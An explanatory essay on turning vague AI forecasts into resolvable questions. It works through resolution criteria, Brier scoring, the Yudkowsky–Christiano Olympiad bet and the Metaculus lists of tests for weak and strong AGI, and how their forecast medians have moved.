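# Turning vague AI forecasts into resolvable questions: AGI, automated AI researchers and general-purpose robots

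## What a forecast needs before it can be scored

AI forecasting means putting a probability or a date on a future event in artificial intelligence, such as the arrival of a machine that can do most human work. Volunteers do it on forecasting platforms, traders on prediction markets (where a contract pays out if the event occurs), experts in surveys, and AI companies in their plans and safety policies. Someone later has to check what happened and declare the outcome, which forecasters call resolving the question. The resolution criteria are the written rules for doing this, and the resolver is the person, panel, platform or model that applies them. Operationalisation is the earlier step of replacing a vague phrase with conditions that people can check.

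Writing rules for resolving a forecast is hard in any field. Bloomberg Law's *Uncertain Bets on Greenland, Venezuela Test Prediction Markets* (2026) described platforms struggling to write rules that fit messy events, when traders had put more than $2.4 million into one market on whether the United States would acquire Greenland. AI forecasts have the added problem that the words forecasters most want to use have no agreed meaning.

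Two honest people can agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether the forecast "we will have AGI by 2030" was correct. AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI as capable as people across most kinds of task. Suppose that in December 2030 a company has a system that writes software and drafts contracts better than most professionals, but cannot cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen and loses its way in any project longer than a few months. Someone who took AGI to mean office work might score the forecast as correct, while someone who took "most kinds of task" to include physical ones might score it as wrong. They may also disagree about whether "we" have a system that the company keeps to itself, whether the system counts if it costs more than the people it could replace, and whether "by 2030" means by the first day of that year or the last.

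### The parts of a question

A question that two people would score alike has six parts. The Manifold market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* shows most of them in a few lines. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, and Manifold is a site where users write their own questions and trade on them in play money.

| Part | What it settles | The Olympiad market |
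|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | An AI attempts the 2025 problems under the time limits for human competitors |
| Threshold | How much of it is enough | A gold-medal score, roughly the top 50 contestants |
| Deadline | By when | A report no later than one month after the contest |
| Evidence source | What the resolver may rely on | Reliable publications |
| Resolver | Who declares the outcome | On Manifold, usually the user who wrote the question |
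| Rule for unforeseen cases | What happens when the criteria do not fit events | Anything else counts as "no" |

Question writers give the last row the least attention, and it causes many of the disputes. Defaulting to "no" is simple, but it penalizes anyone who forecast "yes" for every oversight in the drafting. A writer can instead promise to consult other users, or let a doubtful case pay out in part, in proportion to the resolver's own probability that the condition held. The platform can also annul the question, cancelling it, returning any stakes and scoring nobody. Annulment avoids an arbitrary verdict, but it changes what the forecast meant, because the probability then applies only if the question is not annulled. The strange outcomes that lead to annulment may also be the ones people most wanted to know about.

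### How questions fail

The most obvious failure is ambiguity, where a term in the question has several meanings. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, gives the example of asking whether Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car firm, will expand to London. "Expand" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. The guide also offers an easy test. If a forecaster's written reasoning is about what the question means rather than what will happen, the criteria were too loose.

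A question with clear wording can still be underspecified, meaning that its rules don't cover every possible outcome. For example, a question might resolve "yes" if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than human transcribers. If an article then finds that the software does better on recordings of office meetings but worse on nearly everything else, the criteria don't determine the answer.

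A resolution is spurious when the rules give the wrong answer because the outcome meets the literal criteria but not the intent of the question, or the reverse. For example, someone worried about governments seizing control of AI might ask whether a state will nationalise an AI lab. If a government then nationalised a failing car maker to rescue it, and the company owned a self-driving research division, the question would resolve "yes" on a literal reading.

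Some questions resolve cleanly but provide little information, because the outcome depends on something uninteresting. For example, the date when an AI first beats people at the video game Angry Birds depends mostly on whether any capable team tries. The choice of threshold can cause a similar problem. Machines may be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before they can do 100%, because of a few unusual occupations that nobody had in mind.

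### Easy to check, or worth knowing

Much of the difficulty is that a question writer wants questions to be both important and checkable, and these goals conflict. "Will AI take-off be slow?" is important, but nobody could score it. "Will world output double over four years before it first doubles in one year?" keeps most of the importance and is checkable in principle, though perhaps only decades from now. "Will somebody build a StarCraft II program as strong as DeepMind's AlphaStar for under $10,000 of computing by the end of 2020?" would have been easy to settle on time, but we would learn little about take-off from the answer. Each step towards checkability replaces the subject of the forecast with a measurable proxy.

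Question writers sometimes use expert judgement to keep a question close to its intended meaning. One question asked whether a neural network would reach 70% on a set of school mathematics problems by 2021. It could also resolve "yes" if a council of experts found it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model if it tried, or judged a result on another test equally impressive. The first of these alternatives is a counterfactual criterion, meaning that it depends on a situation that may never occur. Both alternatives make the answer depend less on who happened to run which benchmark, but forecasters then have to predict the council's judgement as well as the technology.

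Shared definitions are another remedy. An open-source dictionary of AI terms was proposed in 2019 so that writers could cite a tested definition instead of drafting a new one for each question. Each release had a version number, so later readers could find the wording a forecaster had seen, and writers could mark a word to show that they were departing from its standard meaning. The dictionary counts a job as "automatable" once some machine does it better than a worker of median skill, "with 6 months of training or less", and costs no more than 10,000 times as much as that worker. As of 2019, elevator operator met this definition, but ambulance driver and epidemiologist did not. The definition is much more precise than ordinary usage, but a job can meet it even if no employer would buy the machine, and it is unclear whether the six months of training apply to the worker or the machine. A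 shared dictionary spreads such flaws to the questions that use it, but each flaw needs to be fixed only once.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose own AGI questions rely on lists of tests, has tried to avoid the problem with what it calls indexes. An index replaces a vague question, such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030, with a set of small questions that have ordinary criteria. Whoever creates the index gives each question a weight and decides whether a "yes" raises or lowers the total. The forecasts then combine into a single number between -100 and 100. For a trial version, workshop participants proposed what they would ask an oracle about the world just before AGI arrived, narrowed the list to eight questions through debate, and each distributed ten points among them. Two questions tied for first place, one on legislation to make companies comply with their safety policies,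 with outside audits and transparency, and the other on a public list of AI safety incidents.

An index has the advantage that no single badly worded question can decide the result. But the choice of questions and weights is still vague, and Metaculus allows it to be as informal as the author likes. Two people who mean different things by "readiness" will build different indexes, and no later event can show which was right. An index is probably best understood as a summary of the forecasts on its questions.

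### The Brier score, and what 52% means

Once a question has resolved, the most common way to mark a forecast is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In the form used for yes-or-no questions, let *p* be the probability the forecaster gave and let *o* be 1 if the answer was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". The score is

(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. Someone who gave 90% to a thing that happened scores 0.01; had it not happened, the score would be 0.81. Giving 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. Forecasters compare their averages over many questions, since one result says very little about skill.

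The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster really believes the chance of "yes" is *q* but submits *p*, the score to expect is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is the uncertainty of the question itself and the forecaster can do nothing about it. The first is a penalty for misreporting, and it vanishes only when *p* equals *q*. (A question on whether AI will end civilisation is an awkward exception, as nobody would be there to collect the penalty for saying "no".)

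However, *q* is the chance that the resolver will declare "yes", which may differ from the chance of the event people care about. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, in the sense everyone has in mind. After reading the criteria, she concludes that the question would resolve "yes" in 80% of the worlds where AGI arrives by then and, wrongly, in 10% of the worlds where it does not.

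| | Resolves "yes" | Resolves "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens as meant | 48% | 12% | 60% |
| It does not happen | 4% | 36% | 40% |
| Total | 52% | 48% | 100% |

Her best forecast on the question is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. If she instead submits 60%, her actual belief about AGI, her expected score is 0.2560, slightly worse than the 0.2496 she would expect from submitting 52%. The scoring rule therefore penalizes her for reporting her probability of AGI, which is what everyone wanted to know.

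So a journalist who reports that "forecasters give AGI a 52% chance" understates this forecaster's estimate of 60% by eight points. The same correction won't work for every forecast, because the gap depends on how often the forecaster expects the question to resolve yes if AGI arrives (here 80%) and if it doesn't (10%). Recovering her estimate requires both rates: (0.52 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.60. The platform would also display 52% for a second forecaster who puts those rates at 95% and 20%, but his estimate for AGI itself would be about 43%.

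The error can run in either direction. With her rates of 80% and 10%, the forecast on the question will be too low for any belief above one in three and too high for any belief below it. Somebody who thinks the event only 5% likely should forecast 13.5%, and most of that figure is the chance of a spurious "yes". For unlikely events, then, a published probability can mostly reflect how loosely the question was drafted.

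The verdict needs the same care because it can be wrong. On these numbers, there is about a 92% chance that the event occurred if the verdict is "yes", and still a 25% chance if it is "no".

### The Olympiad bet

A disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano is about as clear an example as the subject offers of a forecast that can be scored. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected AI progress to be fast and jumpy, while Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected it to be smoother. In November 2021 they looked for a concrete question on which their predictions differed and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% win gold. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) defines the question as whether an AI built before the contest would be able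 to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for testing AI on the Olympiad. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

Christiano measured the result in "epistemic credit" rather than money, meaning how much more weight an onlooker should give to the winner's views. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given that outcome twice the probability Christiano did, which is worth one bit of credit (the base-2 logarithm of 2). If none did, Christiano would have given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of 1.1, which is worth about an eighth of a bit. Christiano later added that neither man had thought hard about the question and that an onlooker could reasonably change their views very little.

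In July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six problems perfectly, scoring 35 points out of 42, within the time limit and working in ordinary language. The Olympiad's president confirmed the score. OpenAI also announced gold-level performance. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the company had tested an experimental model under the contestants' rules. The gold cutoff was 35, so one point fewer would have changed the answer to "no".

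On the Brier score, Yudkowsky gets (0.16 − 1)² ≈ 0.71 and Christiano gets (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85. Yudkowsky did better, but both did far worse than someone who had said 50%. People can easily miss this when they retell the story as a prediction that came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) words the forecast as a flat statement that an AI earns gold by 2025 and lists it as a "hit" for Yudkowsky, with two AI checkers agreeing. Yudkowsky had thought this more likely than Christiano did, but he had not claimed it was likely.

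Even terms this precise left room for interpretation. The two men had used different deadlines without noticing. Christiano's terms required an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had written of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", partly because he thought the Grand Challenge's requirement that the software be open-source was a foolish obstacle. Early in 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market tied to the bet, argued over whether a new OpenAI model could settle it by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. One trader argued that this would prove the capability, but another thought the wording plainly ruled it out. Christiano wrote on Manifold that by then he would judge on the 2025 contest alone.

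Before that contest he also posted a long note explaining how he would resolve the question. An AI would get no partial credit on a problem. It could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best one, but it could split its computing across a hundred approaches and choose among them by an automatic rule. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If it was unclear whether a jury would have passed the solutions, and there was no defensible claim to gold, he would resolve to his own probability that they deserved full marks. The note also had a rule for companies that published times for some problems but not others. He wrote that he doubted several of these situations would come up.

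The Olympiad's review covered DeepMind's answers but, as Luong and Lockhart noted, not the system or the process behind them. We therefore have only DeepMind's word that the model kept to the time limit and that nobody adjusted it after seeing the problems. Christiano had written in his note that he would give a developer the benefit of the doubt if the attempt came within a week of the contest and nothing suggested tampering. DeepMind published on July 21, within that week. OpenAI's result had less outside checking because, according to a commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the company had not joined the Olympiad's own testing of AI models. When OpenAI's result came out, one reader of Christiano's post thought it did not yet meet the standard of the bet but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it fully satisfied Yudkowsky's wording.

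Two other markets on the same contest resolved differently because one added a requirement. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which required only that an AI win gold before the end of 2025, resolved "yes" for mathematics. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "no", because outsiders had to be able to run the model. A trader objected, citing a preprint in which researchers had got correct solutions from a public model. The market's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times, and that people who already know the answers can always nudge a machine towards them. The creator offered to refund "yes" bettors double their lost winnings if the same prompting method and models reached gold on the 2026 problems.

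Polymarket, a large real-money market, asked whether any AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Its rules named two resolution sources, the Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, each with its own conditions. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, made a similar choice. For its question *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, the verifiers were the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the prize. In the last Polymarket trades listed on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a third-party record, a "yes" share that would pay a dollar sold for a tenth of a cent. Traders were almost certain of a "no", even though the Olympiad's president had confirmed a gold-medal score for an AI that year. If the market did resolve to "no", the resolution was spurious, and the fault was in the evidence source, because the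 event, threshold and deadline were all properly specified.

An IMO gold medal may also have been the wrong thing to ask about. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argued that the medals revealed little about what AI could newly do, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve and the sixth was far harder than any they had solved. Christiano had seen the weakness in 2022. Four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, computers can solve some kinds of problem almost mechanically, and an AI with four contests to try might need only one lucky year. He was more confident that AI would struggle with the hardest problems, so he also forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest one. To make that forecast checkable, he had to define "hardest" in advance with a rule about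 problem numbers and topics. Commenters soon found past contests where the rule, or a small variation on it, would have picked a problem that a computer could solve mechanically, and he conceded that they had a point.

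## Two Metaculus questions that define AGI by lists of tests

The Olympiad bet was about one skill, so one contest could settle it. No single contest covers "most kinds of task", so the two best-known AGI questions on Metaculus use lists of tests. Forecasters predict when the public will first learn of a single AI system that passes every test on the list. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a user called Anthony chose tests that a typical college graduate could complete easily. Seven months later Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, wrote a stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), with tests that at least some humans can pass. About 1,800 people have forecast on the weaker question and 1,900 on the stricter one.

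### The weaker list

The original wording, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) preserves, has five clauses.

| Clause | Requirement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Untested in that form |
| Winograd schemas | Score 90% on a robust version, such as WinoGrande | Met |
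| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016), working from images of the pages | Met, leaving aside an early limit on training data |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn the game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play | Untested on a general system |
| Unified system | Do all this as one system, able for example to explain its exam answers | Probably met, but a matter of judgement |

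The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest in which judges typed messages to a hidden program and a hidden person. Its silver medal was for a program that judges could not tell from the person by text alone. No program ever won it, and the organisers held the last contest in 2019, a few months before the question opened. In the closest large experiment, in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego had judges chat for five minutes with a model and a person side by side. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. It is unclear from the question's criteria whether a five-minute chat is the right type of test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) could cite results on Turing's imitation game only for earlier GPT models, not for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

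A system can fail this test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. If a judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, a commercial chatbot will refuse in a way that few people would. A developer could probably train that behavior out of a model, but the question resolves only if somebody does so. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* made the related point that a very capable system may still be unconvincing when it pretends to be human.

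Winograd schemas are short puzzles about pronouns. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Language models passed 90% on the original set in 2019 and on the larger WinoGrande set a few years later, so this clause was nearly out of date when Anthony wrote it.

The SAT clause is just as easy for systems of the kind that win Olympiad gold. AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The original wording caused trouble because it allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Presumably Anthony wanted to test mathematical skill rather than memory of old papers. But developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and one Manifold trader doubted that anybody would filter out SAT questions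 "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Developers also rarely publish what they trained on, so outsiders could not have checked. The current wording sensibly drops the limit, but older and newer forecasts are therefore for slightly different questions. Forecasters who chose a late date because of the limit no longer have that reason for it.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 platform game in which the player must make many correct moves before scoring, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no feedback. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) described an agent that scored 74,500 points after one human demonstration. It practised from starting points along the demonstrated route, so it did not have to discover the whole route alone. This falls short of the clause because the agent could do nothing else, it had help beyond the screen and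 the controls, and the clause is based on rooms, not points. The 100-hour limit is also tight for that kind of learning, since it allows only 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, and agents of that generation often trained on billions.

General-purpose models start with a lot of knowledge about games, probably including walkthroughs of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The best evidence that they could also explore an unfamiliar game comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments without written instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. AGI Society adds that it scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, and that it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. However, ARC-AGI-3 waits for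 the player's next move, whereas *Montezuma's Revenge* needs jumps timed to a fraction of a second. A model might fail just because it is slow, unless testers are allowed to pause the game between frames. The phrase "the equivalent of" 100 hours seems to allow pausing, but nobody has had to rule on it.

Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes, compared with 100 hours on Anthony's list. Even so, the median forecast in November 2025, from only 62 people, was that AI would manage this by April 2026.

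The "unified" clause was meant to exclude a set of specialised programs assembled for the purpose. One model that handles text and images and can discuss what it is doing probably satisfies it. It is less clear whether a model plus the software around it does, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how much that software can matter. The clause also rules out pooling the achievements of several models. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra was then used to formalise and verify it. AGI Society noted that the proof still awaited independent scrutiny, and pointed out that Astra cannot necessarily do what several systems achieve together.

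### Who could declare it

Each of the five clauses looks achievable for the systems of late 2026, yet the question was still open in the second half of the year. To resolve it, someone must demonstrate a system that meets the criteria, or the system's developers must make a "confident credible statement" that it can. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

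So OpenAI could perhaps settle the matter by publishing a paragraph about pronouns and Atari games, but it has no obvious reason to do so. Executives have made much broader claims. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society noted, neither man specified a definition or a test. Their remarks therefore don't count as a developer's statement that a system meets these criteria.

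Under the rules, the answer is the date when the public first heard of the system and its capabilities, even if the panel rules later. If the panel decided in 2029 that GPT-6 Astra had been able to pass the whole list, the question would presumably resolve to September 2026.

### The stricter list

Barnett's question keeps the requirement of a single unified system and replaces the tests.

| Clause | Requirement | Position in late 2026 |
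|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio files, in which judges try to unmask the machine | Untested in that form |
| Assembly | Put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people | No known demonstration |
| Question answering | Average at least 90% on a large multiple-choice dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Met |
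| Coding | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

The question specifies a two-hour test, so a few minutes of chat will not count. Judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators think the test is well designed. But a serious version is expensive because it needs many judges and human participants for two hours at a time, and a developer whose model passes gains little that it could not get from an ordinary benchmark.

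The kit Barnett had in mind, a model of the 1979 Ferrari 312 T4 Formula One car, comes with printed assembly guides. The robot must work autonomously, but the testers may equip it with suitable "actuators", meaning motors and hands. This wording is meant to separate the AI's skill from the quality of the hardware, which is hard in practice because nobody can demonstrate the assembly without a hand that can pick up a very small screw. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot, among other bodies. In some set-ups the model commanded the motors directly, and in others it could give more abstract instructions. This is progress towards meeting the assembly requirement, but a model can steer a body competently and still be unable to assemble a kit.

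The question-answering clause has changed since Barnett wrote it. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the Metaculus question, has an older version that requires at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a copy of the Metaculus page stored in February 2026, requires only the average. Leading models passed a 90% average in 2024. The 75% floor was harder because some of the dataset's answers are wrong. Researchers who rechecked part of it in 2024 found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, so a perfect virologist could have scored below 75% on that subject.

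The edit also makes the copied market ambiguous, because Manifold displays the old text but the market is supposed to resolve by the same criteria as Metaculus. If a system averaged 92% and scored 60% in virology, a trader who had read only the Manifold page would think the clause had not yet been met, while one who had followed the link to Metaculus would think it had.

APPS is a collection of programming problems, and its strict measure gives credit only when a program passes every hidden check. Its first-attempt rule prevents developers from generating many programs and submitting the best. For GPT-6 Astra's coding ability, AGI Society lists a score of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer test of longer work. So APPS has the same problem as the Winograd schemas, which is that it may well be solved but few people have a reason to report it.

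Barnett's question can resolve through a demonstration or a developer's statement, or if a committee of Barnett and two experts decides by majority vote that a system qualifies. The weaker question uses a panel only after a dispute. In principle, the stricter question can therefore resolve without anyone running the model car test.

### Why the hardest test governs a list

Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has a 90% chance of passing each of three tests by some date, and a 40% chance of passing a fourth. The chance that it passes all four cannot exceed 40%, because passing all four requires passing the fourth. It reaches 40% only if the system always passes the other three whenever it passes the fourth.

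At the other extreme, the failures never coincide. The three easier tests then take away 10 percentage points each and the hard one takes away 60, which leaves 10%. If the tests are independent, the answer is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 29%. For any probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of passing everything lies between

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) and min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ).

Progress on an easy test therefore does much less than progress on the hard one.

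| Chances on the four tests | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 40% | 10% | 29% | 40% |
| 100%, 90%, 90%, 40% | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 60% | 30% | 44% | 60% |

Real tests are likely to be towards the upper end of the range, since a model good enough to pass one is usually better at the others. The list is complete only when the last test is passed, so a forecaster's median date for the whole list cannot be earlier than her latest median date for any single test.

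The model car is probably the last requirement on Barnett's list that a system will meet. On Anthony's list, the last requirement may be delayed by the lack of a suitable Turing test rather than by a lack of ability. A forecaster who is 99% sure that a system could pass the test, but sees only a 40% chance that anyone will stage a suitable one by 2028, can give a public demonstration by then at most a 40% chance. News about smarter models won't change that figure much. She can add something to her forecast for the chance of a developer's statement, which is the only alternative to a staged test.

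### A date that recedes while AI advances

Metaculus publishes a community median, the date with half of the weighted forecasts before it and half after. The Decoder reported that the median for the weaker question had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. It was 18 October 2025 by the time a user opened the Manifold market on "weak AGI", and it then began to move later.

| Time of the forecast | Weaker question | Stricter question | Shown by |
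|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved fourteen months later. A newspaper reader could conclude that forecasters had lost faith in AI.

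But a median can move later without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put a 25% probability on weakly general AI arriving before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, about 33% of it fell before mid-June 2026, and the question had not resolved by then. Suppose someone held the August forecast, learned only that nothing had happened, and shared the lost 33% among the remaining dates in proportion to their probability. Their new median would be the point where the old forecast reached 67%, which is in May 2029. The community's actual median in June 2026 was eleven months earlier, so forecasters had come to expect weakly general AI sooner than the passage of time alone would imply.

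This calculation treats the crowd as one careful person, but some users forecast once and never return, and new ones arrive. The backdating rule also means that a day without a resolution isn't completely ruled out, since a later ruling could still be backdated to it. Still, the passage of time is enough to account for the whole slide.

It also fits the idea that nobody is running the tests. If forecasters think a system can already pass, or nearly can, and are mostly waiting for someone to show it, the forecast date should stay slightly ahead of the present. The early part of the forecast did this. In August 2025, the date by which forecasters saw a 25% chance was about five months away. In June 2026, Metaculus gave that date as 11 November 2026, again about five months away. Traders on Manifold had anticipated the problem, and one repeatedly asked the market's creator what would happen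 if nobody attempted the Loebner-style test. The creator replied that he would follow the majority of industry experts. He basically expected weak AGI by the deadline, he added, but was betting "no" because he doubted the experts would recognise it.

From October 2025 to June 2026, the median forecast for the weaker question moved eight months later, while the median for the stricter question moved four months earlier. If forecasters had lost confidence in AI generally, both medians should have moved later. Changes in wording can't explain the weaker question's later median either, because dropping the limit on SAT exams made its list of tests easier.

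The passage of time only partly explains why the stricter question's median moved from April 2030 to June 2033 between February and October 2025. In February, forecasters put a quarter of the probability before October 2026. Even if a tenth of the total was on dates before October 2025, ruling out those dates would have moved the median only to about the end of 2031. The other year and a half must have come from forecasters who changed their minds or from the roughly 300 who joined during those months.

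By the second half of 2026, the slide toward later dates had reversed. The median for the weaker question was almost ten months earlier than in June, and the median for the stricter question, which requires a robot, was 27 months earlier. Neither list of tests had become a better measure of AGI in the meantime.

### Does AGI need a body?

Barnett's question includes the model car because people do much of their work with their hands. Many adults can assemble a kit from its instructions, and "as capable as people across most kinds of task" seems to include that ability. However, a system that could do every office job but couldn't pilot a robot would transform the economy, and the question might stay open throughout, too late to serve as a warning.

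Other definitions do not require a body. *Forecasting AGI*, which compares the platforms' predictions, describes a set of Manifold markets by a user called RemNi. These markets count an AI as AGI if it can theoretically perform any intellectual task a human can, including learning quickly and learning from experience. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that the different criteria might explain the gap between Manifold's and Metaculus' dates, and prefers the looser wording as closer to what people mean by AGI. The looser wording may be closer, but it gives a resolver very little to check, and the word "theoretically" makes the question even harder to resolve.

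I think the dispute is mostly about what the forecast is for. Someone planning for mass unemployment in offices should leave out the robot test, while someone asking when machines could run a factory without people should keep it. Forecasters can also ask about physical skill separately, as questions about household robots do. Combining cognitive and physical tests in one list produces a date that is hard to use for either purpose.

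### The text or the title

The median forecast reflects a question's criteria only if forecasters read them. People have quoted forecasts from these questions as the date when AI will beat humans at all relevant tasks, which neither list requires. Some forecasters may make the same mistake and enter their date for "AGI" in whatever sense they use the word. They have little scoring incentive to follow the criteria instead, because the questions could stay open for a very long time. The weaker question has a scheduled resolution date of January 2200.

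Another Metaculus question offers some indirect evidence. It asks how many months will separate weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI, and its median is 28.1. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for Barnett's "general AI". With the figures from October 2025, the gap is almost three years. Going by the questions' titles, these forecasts put superintelligence before general intelligence, which makes no sense. They make more sense if forecasters on the stricter question had read its criteria as far as the model car. However, adding medians from different groups of people is imprecise, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence.

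Answers to another group of questions suggest the opposite. For five years after AGI, forecasters expected world economic growth of 7.41% a year and an American employment rate of 39.7%, about a third below the current level. Those forecasts are about a machine that has taken over much of the economy, and passing four tests would not by itself cause that. Fewer than 40 people had answered each question. The crowd most likely includes both people forecasting the tests and people forecasting such a machine, in proportions that nobody knows.

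### Too weak, or too strict?

The tests on both lists are mostly short. Apart from assembling the car and practising an Atari game, which can take hours, the longest is a two-hour conversation. An AI could pass them all and still be unable to replace most office workers, because it loses track of projects that last for weeks. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance of "yes", though it had very few traders. It resolves "yes" if its creator thinks it absurd to call the system that meets Metaculus's criteria AGI. As a rough guide, the creator would look for fundamental limits that stop the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war.

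The lists can also be too strict. A system that was already changing the world could fail a test because it refused a request or had a clumsy gripper. The same list can therefore cause a question to resolve wrongly in either direction.

In 2022 Barnett wrote another question that leaves out the car and the benchmarks and asks only when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. "Informed" means the judges, and the people competing with the machine to seem human, understand how AI systems tend to fail. "Adversarial" means they are all trying to expose the machine. A good judge can probe for mathematics, common sense or memory without anyone listing those skills in advance, so the test can become harder as AI improves. In principle, a single test also avoids the problem of combining several requirements. But the question now depends entirely on a Turing test that nobody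 has rushed to run, and the machine still has to pretend to be a person. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, kept the two-hour Turing test as one item on a list.

### A percentage instead of a pass

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score from 0% to 100%. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its choice of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to go together. The framework adapts human tests to machines in ten areas and gives each area ten points.

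| Area (ten points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Processing speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

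The score shows partial progress. Both models would fail a pass-or-fail list, but the score shows that GPT-5 gained six points in mathematics and none in storing new memories. None of the areas is physical, so there is no equivalent of the Ferrari test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits the framework for taking its areas from an existing theory. This stops a developer from passing by choosing the areas where its model is strong. But the definition leaves unclear whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it.

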